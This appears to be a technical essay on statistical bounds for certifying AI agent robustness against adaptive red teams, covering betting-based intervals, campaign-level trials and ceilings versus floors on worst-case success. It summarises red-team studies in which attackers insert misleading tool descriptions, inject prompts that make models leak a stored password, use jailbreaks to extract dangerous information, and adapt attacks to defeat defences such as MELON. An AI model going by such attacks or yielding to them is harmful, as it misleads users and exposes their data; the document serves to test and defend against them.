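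But the tester does not know the p_t, so cannot know their variance. Howard and colleagues use an "empirical Bernstein" bound, which estimates the variance from the scores. In the running example, their simplest formula gives a two-sided margin of about 3.9 points, no better than Azuma-Hoeffding's, because it has a large constant term. At 10,000 trials with 300 failures, its margin is 0.9 points, against 1.2 for Azuma-Hoeffding. They recommend other versions that have to be solved numerically. For pass-or-fail scores, the formula for F failures is simpler and tighter at 1,000 trials, but a tester who gives partial credit needs something like the empirical Bernstein bound.

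### Betting against each candidate rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, turn the betting game into a general method of estimation. They set up a separate game for every candidate success rate m, in which a gambler starts with one dollar and buys tickets at price m. A trial with score X multiplies his wealth by 1 + λ(X − m). He may choose a new λ for each trial, based on the earlier scores.

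If m is the true success rate, the tickets are fairly priced, and the gambler is unlikely ever to reach 20 dollars. If m is wrong, a gambler with a good strategy can make a lot of money. The tester discards each candidate m whose gambler reaches 20 dollars, and the remaining candidates form the confidence interval. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, these intervals were much narrower than Hoeffding's when the data had low variance.

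The usual version of this method assumes that the success rate, given the history, is the same on every trial. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that this condition is equivalent to the gambler's wealth being a martingale when he bets against the true rate. They allow an adversary to choose the distribution of the next score after seeing the history and the gambler's bets, but its mean must stay the same. Under this rule, a red team could change its attacks in any way that leaves their success rate unchanged.

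Suppose the team breaks the rule. The agent passes its first 300 trials, and the gamblers bet almost everything on each pass, so the tester discards every success rate below about 99%. The red team then discovers the invoice attack, which the agent withstands 70% of the time, and uses it for the next 700 trials. The average of the p_t over all 1,000 trials is now at most 79%, but the floor is still about 99% because the method never brings back a discarded rate.

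The floor of 99% was correct for the first 300 trials, but carrying it forward to later trials is a mistake. Recomputing the interval after every trial would not be enough to fix this, because a gambler who bet heavily early and then stopped would keep his winnings, and his wealth would reflect only the early trials. The formula for F failures avoids both problems because it uses the same λ on every trial and after each one gives a new floor for the average over all trials so far.

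*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) distinguishes claims about every point in time from claims about the average. Evidence against "the success rate is never above 95%" shows only that the rate was above 95% on at least one trial. A certificate needs evidence that the average rate is above 95%, which is harder to get.

### Letting the success rate change

One remedy is to make the changing average the target. Howard and colleagues define their target as the average of the expected scores, each given the history before it. For pass-or-fail trials, this is the average of the p_t, which the Azuma-Hoeffding floor also bounds from below. They say this target may change with every trial and even be random, as it is in a red-team exercise, although none of their own applications involve a random target.

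Choe and Ramdas use the same kind of target to compare forecasters. They assume only that the scores have known limits, not that the forecasters or the world behave consistently over time. Across 25,165 baseball games, they found that Las Vegas betting odds were more accurate on average than the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. To compare two agents that face the same adaptive attacks, a tester could apply the method to the difference between their scores.

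Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply this remedy to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Several organisations supply test records, and a scheduler can use earlier results to decide which organisation supplies the next record. The bound covers the average over the mixture of sources actually used. Akter and colleagues extend the bound to the mixture expected in deployment by adding a term that measures how far apart the two mixtures are.

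Their bounds never failed in 500 simulated runs of each main setting, but they were often too wide to be useful. The researchers wanted to certify that at most 10% of accepted answers contained unsupported claims, but no run achieved this. They could certify a limit of 20% in all 200 runs on one set of questions when they added no noise for privacy, but in none on another dataset.

The second remedy is reweighting, which works if the team draws its attacks from a fixed menu with known probabilities. The tester states a target mix, such as equal shares for every attack. The team may then change the probabilities after every trial, as long as it records them and never sets one to zero. The tester multiplies each score by the attack's share in the target mix, divided by the probability that the team would draw it on that trial. Attacks that the team favours therefore count for less per trial,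 which on average exactly offsets how much more often they are drawn.

For example, let the menu have 50 attacks, one of which is the invoice attack. After round 1, the team uses the invoice attack in half of all trials and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 49. A pass against the invoice attack now counts as 0.04, and a pass against any other attack counts as 1.96. If the agent withstands the invoice attack 70% of the time and the others 99% of the time, the expected weighted score is

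0.5 × 0.70 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 1.96 = 98.4%

This is the agent's average success rate over the 50 attacks, weighting each attack equally. As long as the agent itself does not change, this average stays at 98.4% however the team changes its probabilities, so betting methods again have the constant mean they need.

With the weights, scores range from 0 to 1.96 instead of from 0 to 1, which nearly doubles the margin under a Hoeffding-type bound. This still lowers the floor far less than Akter and colleagues' correction, which would lower it by 48 points here because the invoice attack makes up 50% of the trials and 2% of the target mix. If the team drew some attack with a probability close to zero, that attack's weight could be enormous. Howard and colleagues use this kind of weighting to estimate treatment effects in experiments where the assignment probabilities change, and they require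 those probabilities to stay away from zero and one.

The red team concentrated on the invoice attack because it was the agent's weak point, but reweighting reduces it to one attack in fifty again. That is right for a buyer who expects all 50 attacks equally often, but it would badly mislead one who expects attackers to find the weak point as the red team did.

### Choosing test questions adaptively

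Two recent papers show how much adaptive sampling can save when the items to be tested are fixed. *CELEUS*, from June 2026, estimates a model's error rate on a large benchmark. The model answers every question, but the tester needs a correct label or a judgment for only some of the answers. A smaller model first gives each question a surrogate score, which is a guess at the error. The method then samples more often from questions where the guess is likely to be wrong. After each grade, its estimate uses the guesses for all the ungraded answers and adds a weighted correction for the answer just graded. Given the history, this estimate is correct on average for the whole pool, so the tester can bet on it and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

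The target in the experiments was an interval five percentage points wide. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the median number of graded answers fell by 60%, from 8,144 with standard betting and uniform sampling to 3,242 with the full method. It fell by 54% and 62% on two text-classification benchmarks. A simpler version without surrogate scores or guided sampling reduced the number by 37% to 46%, so most of the gain came from how the method builds its interval rather than how it chooses questions.

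The same paper shows that careless data reuse can make an interval unreliable. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, uses the same evaluated questions to divide the benchmark into groups and to compute the interval. In a synthetic test designed to expose this problem, its interval missed the true error rate 16.1% of the time, although the nominal limit was 5%. The interval from *CELEUS* missed it 2.1% of the time.

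In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), Hsu and Shekhar use the records of older models to predict which questions a new model will get right. They compare two ways of building the test supermartingales and several rules for choosing the next question. No selection rule was best in all of their synthetic settings, and choosing questions uniformly at random was often competitive.

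One reason is that a sampling rule that concentrates on a few questions gives the others small probabilities and therefore large weights, so the gambler must bet less to avoid going into debt. In a test with 500 questions, where the rules could use the model's true chance of success on each, betting needed many more questions with a rule designed to gather evidence faster than with uniform sampling.

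In both papers, the tester adapts which questions to sample from a set fixed before the evaluation starts, and a question does not become harder when the model answers an earlier one well. A red team that picks from a fixed menu of attacks could use these methods too. A team that writes a new attack in round 7 could not, because no weight can correct for the attack's zero probability of being sampled in rounds 1 to 6.

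## The case for counting each whole campaign as one trial

Under martingale bounds, a red team can write a new attack in round 7, but the floor then covers an average that depends on which attacks the team writes. A tester who wants a target that is fixed before the exercise starts can instead count each whole campaign as one trial. The team can adapt as much as it likes during a campaign, which scores 1 if the agent never fails and 0 otherwise. Before the next campaign, the tester erases everything the attacker has learned and draws a fresh task.

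Because nothing carries over from one campaign to the next, the scores are independent, and each has the same probability of being 1, the campaign survival rate. The tester can apply the Clopper-Pearson bound directly and needs no martingale.

In the invoice example, suppose the team repeated the exercise from scratch 100 times and kept one trial from round 2 of each repetition. It would then have 100 independent tosses of an 84% coin, so the Clopper-Pearson bound would be valid.

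The rounds within a campaign may depend on each other in any way. They can all use the same task, and the agent can remember earlier rounds. This dependence affects the survival rate but not the validity of the bound.

### A test of how agents choose tools

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh applied this idea to one step of an agent's work, choosing a tool, in the first version of their paper, *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (2025). The May 2026 version calls the method LLMCert-T and reports upper bounds instead of lower bounds.

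An agent with access to hundreds of tools cannot read every description, so a search program called a retriever compares the user's request with the descriptions and gives the agent a shortlist. The agent then chooses by name and description, without seeing the code, so anyone who can publish a tool can attack the agent by writing a misleading description.

In LLMCert-T, the pool has 300 tools and the shortlist has 10. Each campaign starts with a randomly drawn user request. An attacking LLM writes five tools and adds them to the pool, the retriever selects the shortlist, and the agent picks a tool. Another LLM judges whether that tool satisfies the request. If it doesn't, the campaign ends as a failure. Otherwise, the attacker learns which tool the agent picked and replaces its own five with new ones meant to be more persuasive. The agent survives if it picks a suitable tool in all ten rounds.

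For a request to book a meeting room, for example, the attacker wrote a tool called "TimeBridge Pro [official]" and described it as verified and enterprise-grade. The tool did not book anything, but the agent chose it over the real booking tool.

Yeon and colleagues tested four small open-weight models as agents, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and ran 1,000 campaigns for each main setting. With no inserted tools, the lower bounds on the share of correct choices ranged from 69% to 75%. The table gives upper bounds on the survival rate of one model, Llama-3.1 8B. The last column is for an attacker that keeps revising its tools but never learns what the agent picked.

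| Inserted tools | No attack | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 10 rounds, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors that look better than the right tool | 81% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 37% |
| Near-duplicates that crowd the shortlist | 81% | 55% | 33% | 20% | 24% |
| Tools that demand administrator rights | 81% | 77% | 70% | 65% | 79% |
| Tools that provoke a refusal | 81% | 79% | 76% | 73% | 84% |

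The ceiling was 75% after ten rounds of a fifth attack, which diverts the agent to a related but different request. With 1,000 campaigns, the ceilings are only two or three percentage points above the observed rates. The agent survived about 18% of campaigns in the distractor test, which would also support a floor of about 16% against the same attacker.

Comparing 20% with the 81% for no attack exaggerates the effect of the inserted tools, because the agent chooses only once in the clean test and has to be right ten times in a full campaign. An agent that made a random mistake 23% of the time would survive ten rounds only 7% of the time, even with no attacker. A ten-round test without inserted tools would show how much of the drop comes from repetition. Repetition seems to account for little of it, since the agent survived ten rounds of the milder attacks more than 70% of the time. The agent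 seems to make its ordinary mistakes on the same requests every time.

Yeon and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mostly from feedback from the agent's choices rather than the number of attempts. Their figures support this for distractors but not for near-duplicates. With distractors, going from one round to ten lowers the ceiling by 30 points, but an attacker without feedback lowers it by only 13. Another attacker without feedback wrote ten candidates in parallel and kept the one the retriever scored highest, which left a ceiling of 43%. With near-duplicates, feedback accounts for only 4 of the 35 points.

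The comparison is harder to interpret for the milder attacks because some ceilings without feedback are higher than the 81% for no attack, and one reaches 93%. Inserted tools are unlikely to help the agent, so these tests probably use a looser criterion for success than the clean test does.

In *GPT-Red*, an attacker that could see the result of each query before writing the next succeeded more often than one that used the same number of queries for independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

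The attacker in LLMCert-T sees only the agent's latest choice, which could make it too weak, so Yeon and colleagues also tried one that saw all the earlier choices and the retriever's scores. The ceilings fell by at most three points. Increasing the number of inserted tools mattered much more. With distractors, the ceiling was 39% for one inserted tool, 20% for five and 9% for ten. A survival rate therefore describes an agent against a particular attacker with a particular budget.

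The campaigns ran in five batches of 200, each with its own random seed, which allows a rough check on their independence. In the distractor test, survival ranged from 13% to 21% across the batches, about what independent campaigns would produce. For the refusal and diversion attacks, the batches differed by only two or three percentage points, less than independent campaigns usually would. The batches may have shared many requests, in which case the 1,000 campaigns are weaker evidence about new requests than the calculation assumes.

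### Whole conversations as trials

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, used the same approach to measure how often a model gives dangerous information during a conversation. Each trial is a five-question conversation, and the model fails if any of its answers reveals the harmful information the attacker wants.

For each of 68 harmful goals, Wang and colleagues prepared 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They defined several ways to draw a conversation at random. One method picks questions independently and sometimes puts a jailbreak, text meant to defeat the model's safety training, in front of them. Others follow a path of linked questions that ends either anywhere or close to the harmful goal. An adaptive method tends to move towards the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses.

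The next question in an adaptive conversation depends on the model's last reply, so the five answers are not independent. Wang and colleagues drew 50 independent conversations for each goal and method and applied Clopper-Pearson to the conversations.

For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, random questions with jailbreaks gave a median 95% interval of 72% to 94% for the probability of harm. For a goal with this interval, the lower end implies that at most 28% of such conversations stay safe, and the upper end implies that at least 6% do. For Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological weapons, the median interval was 0.1% to 10.6%, so the lower bound on safety was about 89%.

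These medians summarise many goals, and the model may do much worse on some of them. The small samples also limit how high the floor can be. Even if none of the 50 conversations were harmful, the two-sided interval would put the floor on safety at only 93%.

The adaptive method did little better than a fixed path ending near the harmful goal. On cybercrime, both methods gave lower bounds on harm of 19.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1, and their bounds differed by at most four percentage points for the other models. This doesn't contradict the results on tool choice, because the adaptive rule depends only on whether the model refused. An attacker that writes new questions based on the model's replies could gain much more.

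### Survival is stricter than average success

An agent survives a campaign only if it passes every round, so its expected pass rate is at least its survival rate. If the survival rate is at least 90%, the expected pass rate is too. The reverse does not hold, because an agent that passes nine rounds out of ten in every campaign has a pass rate of 90% and a survival rate of zero.

Attackers won 108 of the 945 campaigns run by Jain and colleagues, so the defending models survived 88.6% of the campaigns, but they passed 99.2% of the 13,189 rounds. The formula for F failures, with λ at 0.2, gives a floor of about 99.0% on the models' average success rate over the attacks run. Clopper-Pearson gives a floor of about 86.7% on campaign survival, if the campaigns count as independent draws from the benchmark's mix of scenarios and models.

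In the same data, survival was 94.9% after five rounds and 91.0% after ten, and it was still falling at fifteen. A certificate of survival therefore has to state the length of the campaign as well as the attacker's budget.

The survival rate is the right target when one failure is a disaster. If each failure only means redoing an invoice, the average is more informative, and the survival rate can make a good agent look useless. The agent in the running example passed 970 of 1,000 trials but failed its only campaign, so the lower bound on its survival rate is zero.

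### What the reset erases

Campaigns are independent only if the attacker retains nothing from earlier ones. This is easy to arrange for an LLM attacker, and Yeon and colleagues restart theirs for every campaign. The tester also must not change the attacker's instructions between campaigns. If someone improves the attacker's prompt after reading the first 200 campaigns, the remaining campaigns depend on those 200.

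The agent must also be reset between campaigns if it can remember earlier ones. Whether it remembers earlier rounds within a campaign is a separate choice that can change the result. In a control by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 31 of 54 battles when the defending model started afresh every round, and 17 of 54 when it remembered the previous rounds.

A real red team remembers earlier campaigns, but the reset erases the most useful thing it could remember, which is which attack worked. A campaign ends when the agent fails, so the attacker learns only from unsuccessful attacks during a campaign, and knowing which attack worked could help only in later ones.

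What the red team remembers from earlier campaigns can greatly change the agent's survival rate. Suppose the team in the invoice example runs campaigns of ten rounds with one task each. If it starts from scratch each time and draws every attack at random from a menu of 50, one of which is the invoice attack, the agent survives 85% of campaigns. Once the team knows about the invoice attack and uses it in every round, the agent survives only 3%. A tester who resets the team before each campaign could run thousands of campaigns and certify a floor close to 85%. That floor would be correct for an attacker who knows nothing of earlier campaigns but far too high for one who has read the results.

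Successful attacks often work again. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times each against the model they had first defeated. The attacks succeeded in 67% of the replays, whereas attackers starting from scratch had won only 11% of battles. The sequences came from scenarios in which the model had already failed, so an attacker who kept notes on past successes would gain less in some other scenarios.

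What an attacker learns against one model can also help against another. Yeon and colleagues refined distractor tools against one model for ten rounds, then used them unchanged against a second. When the second model was Llama-3.1, the upper bound on its rate of correct choices was between 35% and 47%, depending on the first model, compared with 50% after the first round of a new attack.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that attacks resembling earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks resembling earlier failures, even when the defending model never changed.

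Some automated red teams use memory from earlier tasks. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) presents PIMiner, an attacker with three levels of memory. It keeps a record of its attempts on the current task, condensed experience from earlier tasks against the same model, and a library of general strategies. If each task is a campaign and the attacker is fully reset between campaigns, it can use only the first of these. The reset would make the scores independent, but the tester would be measuring a weaker attacker than PIMiner as designed.

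Human red-teamers can't be fully reset between campaigns. The tester could hire a new team for each campaign, but establishing a floor of 99% would take 299 teams, even if none succeeded.

A partial solution is to reset the attacker to a saved state instead of a blank one. The red team first explores the agent for as long as it likes and records what it learns. The tester then freezes these notes and gives every new campaign the same copy and a fresh task. Given the notes, the campaigns are independent, and Clopper-Pearson gives a valid floor on survival against an attacker who has read them. In the invoice example, this attacker would know about invoices from the start, and the tester would find a survival rate near 3%. The exploratory campaigns cannot count towards the floor, and the notes cannot improve after they are frozen.

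### Campaigns as the units of a martingale

If the team has to keep learning throughout the exercise, the tester can drop the reset and apply the martingale argument to whole campaigns. Let s_k be the probability that the agent survives campaign k, given the earlier campaigns. The score of campaign k minus s_k is a martingale difference, so the bounds for single trials also apply to campaigns, with the number of campaigns in place of n, and give a lower bound on the average of the s_k.

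*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) uses whole episodes as units in this way. Singh points out that scoring whole episodes does not make them independent. However, a test based on Ville's inequality does not need independence. Singh's test bounds the chance of certifying a system whose failure rate stays above a stated limit in every episode. The formula for F failures gives the stronger claim that the average failure rate is below a limit.

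Dropping the reset hardly lowers the floor. If the agent survives every campaign, the martingale and Clopper-Pearson floors are the same, as they are for single trials. With six failures in 300 campaigns, the martingale floor is 95.3% (λ = 1) and the Clopper-Pearson floor is 96.1%.

Without a reset, however, the floor applies to a different quantity, the agent's average survival rate over the campaigns the team ran, which again depends on what the team discovered and when. Suppose the team in the invoice example runs 40 campaigns and learns about invoices at the end of the twentieth. The agent's survival rate is 85% in the first half and 3% in the second, so the average is 44%, but no attacker in the exercise faced an agent with a 44% chance of survival. A tester who cares about experienced attackers can choose the last 20 campaigns in advance and compute a separate floor for them, but with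 only 20 scores, that floor would be 86% even if the agent survived every campaign.

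## The case that tested attacks give only a ceiling on worst-case success

The floors so far apply either to the attacks a red team made or to an attacker the tester chose. Once the agent is in use, strangers will choose the attacks, so a cautious buyer will ask about p*, the agent's success rate under the worst attack. Sceptics argue that testing can show that p* is low but never that it is high. If the agent withstands the invoice attack 70% of the time, p* is at most 70%, because the worst attack is at least as damaging. But even after the agent has withstood a thousand attacks, one that nobody tried may be worse.

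### From image classifiers to language models

The argument comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model's loss under any particular attack is a lower bound on its loss under the worst one. Equivalently, the model's success rate under a tested attack is a ceiling on its success rate under the worst attack.

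Uesato and colleagues attacked five published defences with stronger methods. Four ended with less than 10% accuracy, including one that fell from 75% to zero. For the fifth, which trains the classifier on attacked images, the ceiling on worst-case accuracy hardly moved from 47%. A model can score well in such a test because it has few weaknesses or because the attack fails to find them, which Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. The score alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

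A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advised researchers to get an upper bound on robustness by running adaptive attacks. It called robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. A few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but random sampling does not find the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

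Nasr and colleagues tested twelve LLM defences, including the two prompt-based ones that their adaptive search defeated. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter its inputs or outputs, and some rely on information hidden from the attacker. The researchers attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work, choosing from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which an LLM rewrites earlier attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

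A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. An attack search designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, so the agent resisted 24% of the time. When the attacker knew how the defence worked, resistance fell to 5%. A tester who had stopped after the first search would have reported a ceiling somewhere above 24%, which was too high but still correct. A floor of 20% from the same data would have been wrong, because the second attack reduced resistance below it.

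Automated search can also miss attacks that people find. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, it succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds took part and one success by anyone was enough. But the number of people needed to find an attack does not matter for a claim about the worst attack.

The results from Nasr and colleagues show that p* is low for most of these defences. They do not show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, or which defence is best, because the team deliberately gave its attackers a lot of computing power and tested each defence in its own setting. In their view, an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

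### Why adaptation cannot spoil the ceiling

The Clopper-Pearson bound remains valid even though the trials depend on one another, so the ceiling on p* needs no martingale inequality. If the attack class includes every attack the red team uses and the agent does not change during the exercise, then p_t is at least p* on every trial, because no attack in the class can lower the agent's success probability below p*.

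We can compare the agent's score with a binomial count by adding an imaginary dummy agent to the same trials. On each trial, a computer draws a new random number u uniformly between 0 and 1. The real agent passes if u is below p_t, and the dummy passes if u is below p*, so their chances of passing are p_t and p*. Since p* is never above p_t, the real agent passes whenever the dummy does. Its total is therefore at least as high as the dummy's, which is the binomial count.

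The red team's choices change p_t but not p*, so the dummy's trials are independent and its total follows a binomial distribution with rate p*. The real agent's total stochastically dominates the dummy's, meaning that for any k, the agent is at least as likely as the dummy to pass k or more trials. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) proves the same result for any sequence of pass-or-fail outcomes by replacing the dependent outcomes with independent ones, one at a time.

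The Clopper-Pearson ceiling is the success rate at which an agent would have only a 5% chance of scoring as low as the tested agent did. It rises with the number of passes. A ceiling computed from the dummy's total would fall below p* in at most 5% of exercises. The real agent's total is never lower than the dummy's, so its ceiling is never lower either and also falls below p* in at most 5% of exercises.

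For 970 passes in 1,000 trials, the ceiling on p* is 97.8%. A tester who wants to be able to stop at any time can instead use an anytime-valid ceiling for independent trials, because the real agent always has at least as many passes as the dummy.

A ceiling computed from all the trials is often much too high, because those trials include weak attacks. In the sliding campaign, the 86 passes in round 10 alone give a ceiling of 93.5%, even with delta divided by ten. It is usually better to run the most damaging attack found so far on fresh tasks. If the team runs the invoice attack 100 more times and the agent passes 70, those trials give a ceiling of about 77.5%, which needs no correction for the earlier search through many attacks.

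The value of p* also depends on whether the attacker can see the task before choosing the attack. Suppose half the tasks involve invoices and half involve calendar entries, and one text always defeats the agent on invoices while another always defeats it on calendar entries. Either text alone leaves the agent with a 50% success rate, but an attacker who matches the text to the task reduces it to zero. The proof covers this attacker if the attack class includes rules for matching attacks to tasks. Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring robustness by scoring each input against the attack that works best on it.

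### Why the same argument gives no floor

The comparison with the dummy cannot justify a floor on p*, because the real agent may score far higher than the dummy, and a high score would then produce a floor far above p*.

Suppose a red team tries 1,000 attacks equally often, and one always works while the others never do. The agent's average success rate over these attacks is 99.9%, but p* is zero. With one trial per attack, the agent passes 999 of 1,000 trials, and the formula for F failures (with λ at 1) gives a floor of 99.4% on the average. That floor is correct for the average but does not hold for p*.

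The team could at least notice the failure and try the attack again. If the agent failed on each of ten fresh tasks, those ten trials would give a ceiling of 26% on p*. But if the team tries only the 999 harmless attacks, the agent passes every trial, and nothing in the results suggests that p* is zero.

No statistical method that uses only the scores can solve this problem. Suppose the attack class is every ten-word email with words from a list of 1,000, which makes 10^30 emails, and agent A withstands all of them. A red team can send at most 1,000 different emails in 1,000 trials, so however it chooses them, there is some email that it has at most a 10^-27 chance of sending to agent A. Now suppose agent B behaves exactly like agent A, except that it always obeys that email.

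For agent B, p* is zero, so a method with 95% confidence must report a floor of zero in at least 95% of exercises. But the two agents produce the same results unless the team sends that one email. The method must therefore also report a floor of zero for agent A about 95% of the time, even though agent A is perfect. To get a useful floor on p*, the tester has to know something about how the agent behaves under attacks nobody tried.

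The image defence that fell from 75% to zero was a real case like Agent B's. Its flaws were there all along, but weaker attacks did not find them.

### A study that changed direction

Yeon and colleagues' study of tool choice changed from lower bounds to upper bounds between versions. In October 2025, they computed a Clopper-Pearson lower bound from whole campaigns and called it a guarantee on the agent's "worst-case performance". The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes a similar claim under the title *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*. The lower bound applied to particular attacking LLMs with a fixed number of inserted tools, and a better attacker could have reduced the agent's success rate below it.

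The May 2026 version reports upper bounds instead. Yeon and colleagues explain that a low upper bound certifies that the true success rate cannot be high, however well the agent does in clean tests. They add that an upper bound suits the question of how high the true rate could be once the agent is deployed. They acknowledge that a stronger generator (the LLM that writes the misleading tools) could produce a smaller bound.

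Their reason is good even for a reader who does not care about the worst attack. A low floor cannot show that an agent is fragile, although the first version presented floors near zero as evidence of this. An agent that passes its only trial gets a floor of 5%, however good it is. A ceiling of 20%, like the lowest ones for Llama-3.1 in the main tests, does show that the agent is weak against that attacker.

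The ceiling also holds for classes that include attackers nobody tested. If an agent survives at most 20% of campaigns against one attacker, it survives at most 20% against the worst attacker in any class that includes the first. A stronger generator could lower the ceiling, but the old one would still be correct.

### Twenty-one scenarios, one turn or fifteen

The security benchmark by Jain and colleagues (ICML 2026) shows how far a score can fall when the attacker can keep trying. In each of its 21 scenarios, an LLM does a task such as reviewing code or answering support tickets while an attacker controls part of what it reads. Attackers almost never won in the first round but won much more often within 15 rounds.

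Claude Opus 4.6 withstood the first attack in all 315 of its battles as defender. If the battles count as independent draws from the benchmark's mix of scenarios and attackers, this result puts a floor of 99% on its success rate against first attempts. Attackers won 25 of the same battles in later rounds. The floor was still correct for the first round, but it is of little use if attackers are expected to try again.

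Opus 4.6 survived 92% of its battles overall but did much worse in one scenario, where its context contained a previous user's password. Attackers got it to reveal the password in 9 of 15 battles. Jain and colleagues then ran 60 new battles on that scenario, and the attackers won 30, which gives a ceiling of 61% on survival. This ceiling needs no correction for picking the worst of 21 scenarios, because Jain and colleagues chose the scenario before running the new battles.

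In six of the 21 scenarios, no attack succeeded in the main experiment, but each scenario had only 45 battles, 15 per defending model. Jain and colleagues warn that these results do not guarantee robustness. They also point out that their LLM attackers sometimes refuse to write an attack, whereas a human attacker might not.

### A floor that names its attacker

Someone who wants to keep the floors can reply that p* also depends on a choice of threat model. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker without limits could change the model's weights, so they ask for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They do not count an attack outside that threat model as breaking the defence. A floor against a named attacker with a stated budget is the same kind of claim, for a much narrower set of attacks.

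Nasr and colleagues accept limits on the attacker too. They regard a defence as secure if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, as with good cryptography, but not if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day. A company may still want to know how its agent performs against attackers who will not use that much computation, and Nasr and colleagues concede that even the filters they defeated can stop unsophisticated attacks.

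Ceilings alone are also a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy an agent. They let a company reject bad agents, but an agent that passes all 1,000 trials has a ceiling of 100% on p*, the same as an untested agent. A floor on the agent's success rate against a capable attacker distinguishes the two.

The bound on a model's survival depends heavily on which model attacks it. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges a conference paper whose review scores are too low for acceptance, and the attacker writes the authors' rebuttal. As the attacker, GPT-5.4 won none of 20 battles, which gives a floor of 86% on Gemini's survival. A second copy of Gemini won 15 of 20, which gives a ceiling of 46%. Both bounds can be correct because they concern different attackers.

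The label on a floor has to cover the attacking program and its instructions as well as the model and the budget. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every team used the same open-weight attacking model but wrote its own program around it. Average attack success differed by 23 percentage points between the best and worst programs.

With such a label, the floor also covers the same attacker with fewer rounds, since an agent that survives fifteen rounds has survived the first five. It may also be informative about ordinary use. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful attacker cannot make a system fail, that is strong evidence that chance events won't either. The floor does not cover a better attacker, which someone may build the following month.

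This reply works as long as the label stays. The October 2025 floors on tool choice were valid for the attackers tested, if the campaigns were independent, but calling those floors worst-case guarantees was a mistake.

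## What it takes to get a floor for the worst attack

The scores alone give no useful floor on p*, so the tester has to add an assumption. It may be that the attack class is small enough to test in full, that the attacker searches it almost as well as anyone could, or that the agent's response to one attack limits its response to similar ones. A tester who can't defend any of these can still draw attacks at random and bound the share of bad ones, but that is a weaker claim than a floor on p*.

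### Testing every attack on a list

Suppose the attack class is a list of 50 texts, including the invoice attack, and the agent starts every trial with no memory of earlier trials. The tester runs each attack on 299 fresh tasks, which takes 14,950 trials, and the agent never fails. The tester can then state with 95% confidence that p* is above 99%.

The tester doesn't need to divide delta by 50, even though any of the 50 separate bounds could be wrong. The claim is false only if the agent's success rate against the worst attack is 99% or less, and in that case the tester makes the claim only if the agent passes all 299 trials against that attack. The chance that it passes them all is at most 0.99^299, just under 5%. Results for the other 49 attacks can only stop the tester from making the claim.

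The same reasoning works when the agent fails some trials. The tester computes a Clopper-Pearson floor for each attack, and the lowest of the 50 is a valid floor on p*. If the agent fails once against one attack and never against the others, the floor is 98.4%.

Even a very good agent will probably fail some trials. One that withstands each attack 99.9% of the time would fail about 15 of the 14,950 trials, and its chance of passing them all is less than one in a million. A tester who wants to certify such an agent at 99% should plan for a few failures and run more trials per attack.

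Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, worked out how many trials such a test needs if the tester can choose each trial after seeing the earlier results. Their problem is to decide whether the lowest of several averages lies above or below a threshold, as when a factory wants to know whether every machine in a batch is reliable enough. For a threshold of 99% and delta at 0.05, their lower bound on the expected number of trials is

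2.65 / d(p*) if p* is below 99%, and 2.65 × (the sum of 1/d(p) over all attacks) if p* is above 99%.

Here p is the agent's success rate against one attack. The Kullback-Leibler divergence d(p) = p·ln(p/0.99) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/0.01) measures how easily trials distinguish p from 99%.

Showing that no attack is bad therefore requires trials on all of them, but a bad attack can be identified from trials on that attack alone. For the invoice attack, which the agent withstands 70% of the time, the lower bound is 3.4 trials. For an agent that never fails against any of the 50 attacks, the lower bound is about 13,200 trials in total. The simple plan of running 299 trials on each attack takes 14,950, which is close to the best possible. If the agent withstands every attack 99.5% of the time, the lower bound rises to about 86,000, because 99.5% is hard to distinguish from 99%.

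A tester who does not know which attack is bad will need more than 3.4 trials to find out. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that any method that treats all attacks alike at the start must try each one some number of times. Before each trial, their method, Murphy Sampling, draws a set of success rates that is plausible given the results so far, accepting only sets in which at least one attack's rate is below the threshold. It then runs the attack with the lowest rate in that set. The trials concentrate on a bad attack if one exists and otherwise spread over the list in the proportions given by the lower bound.

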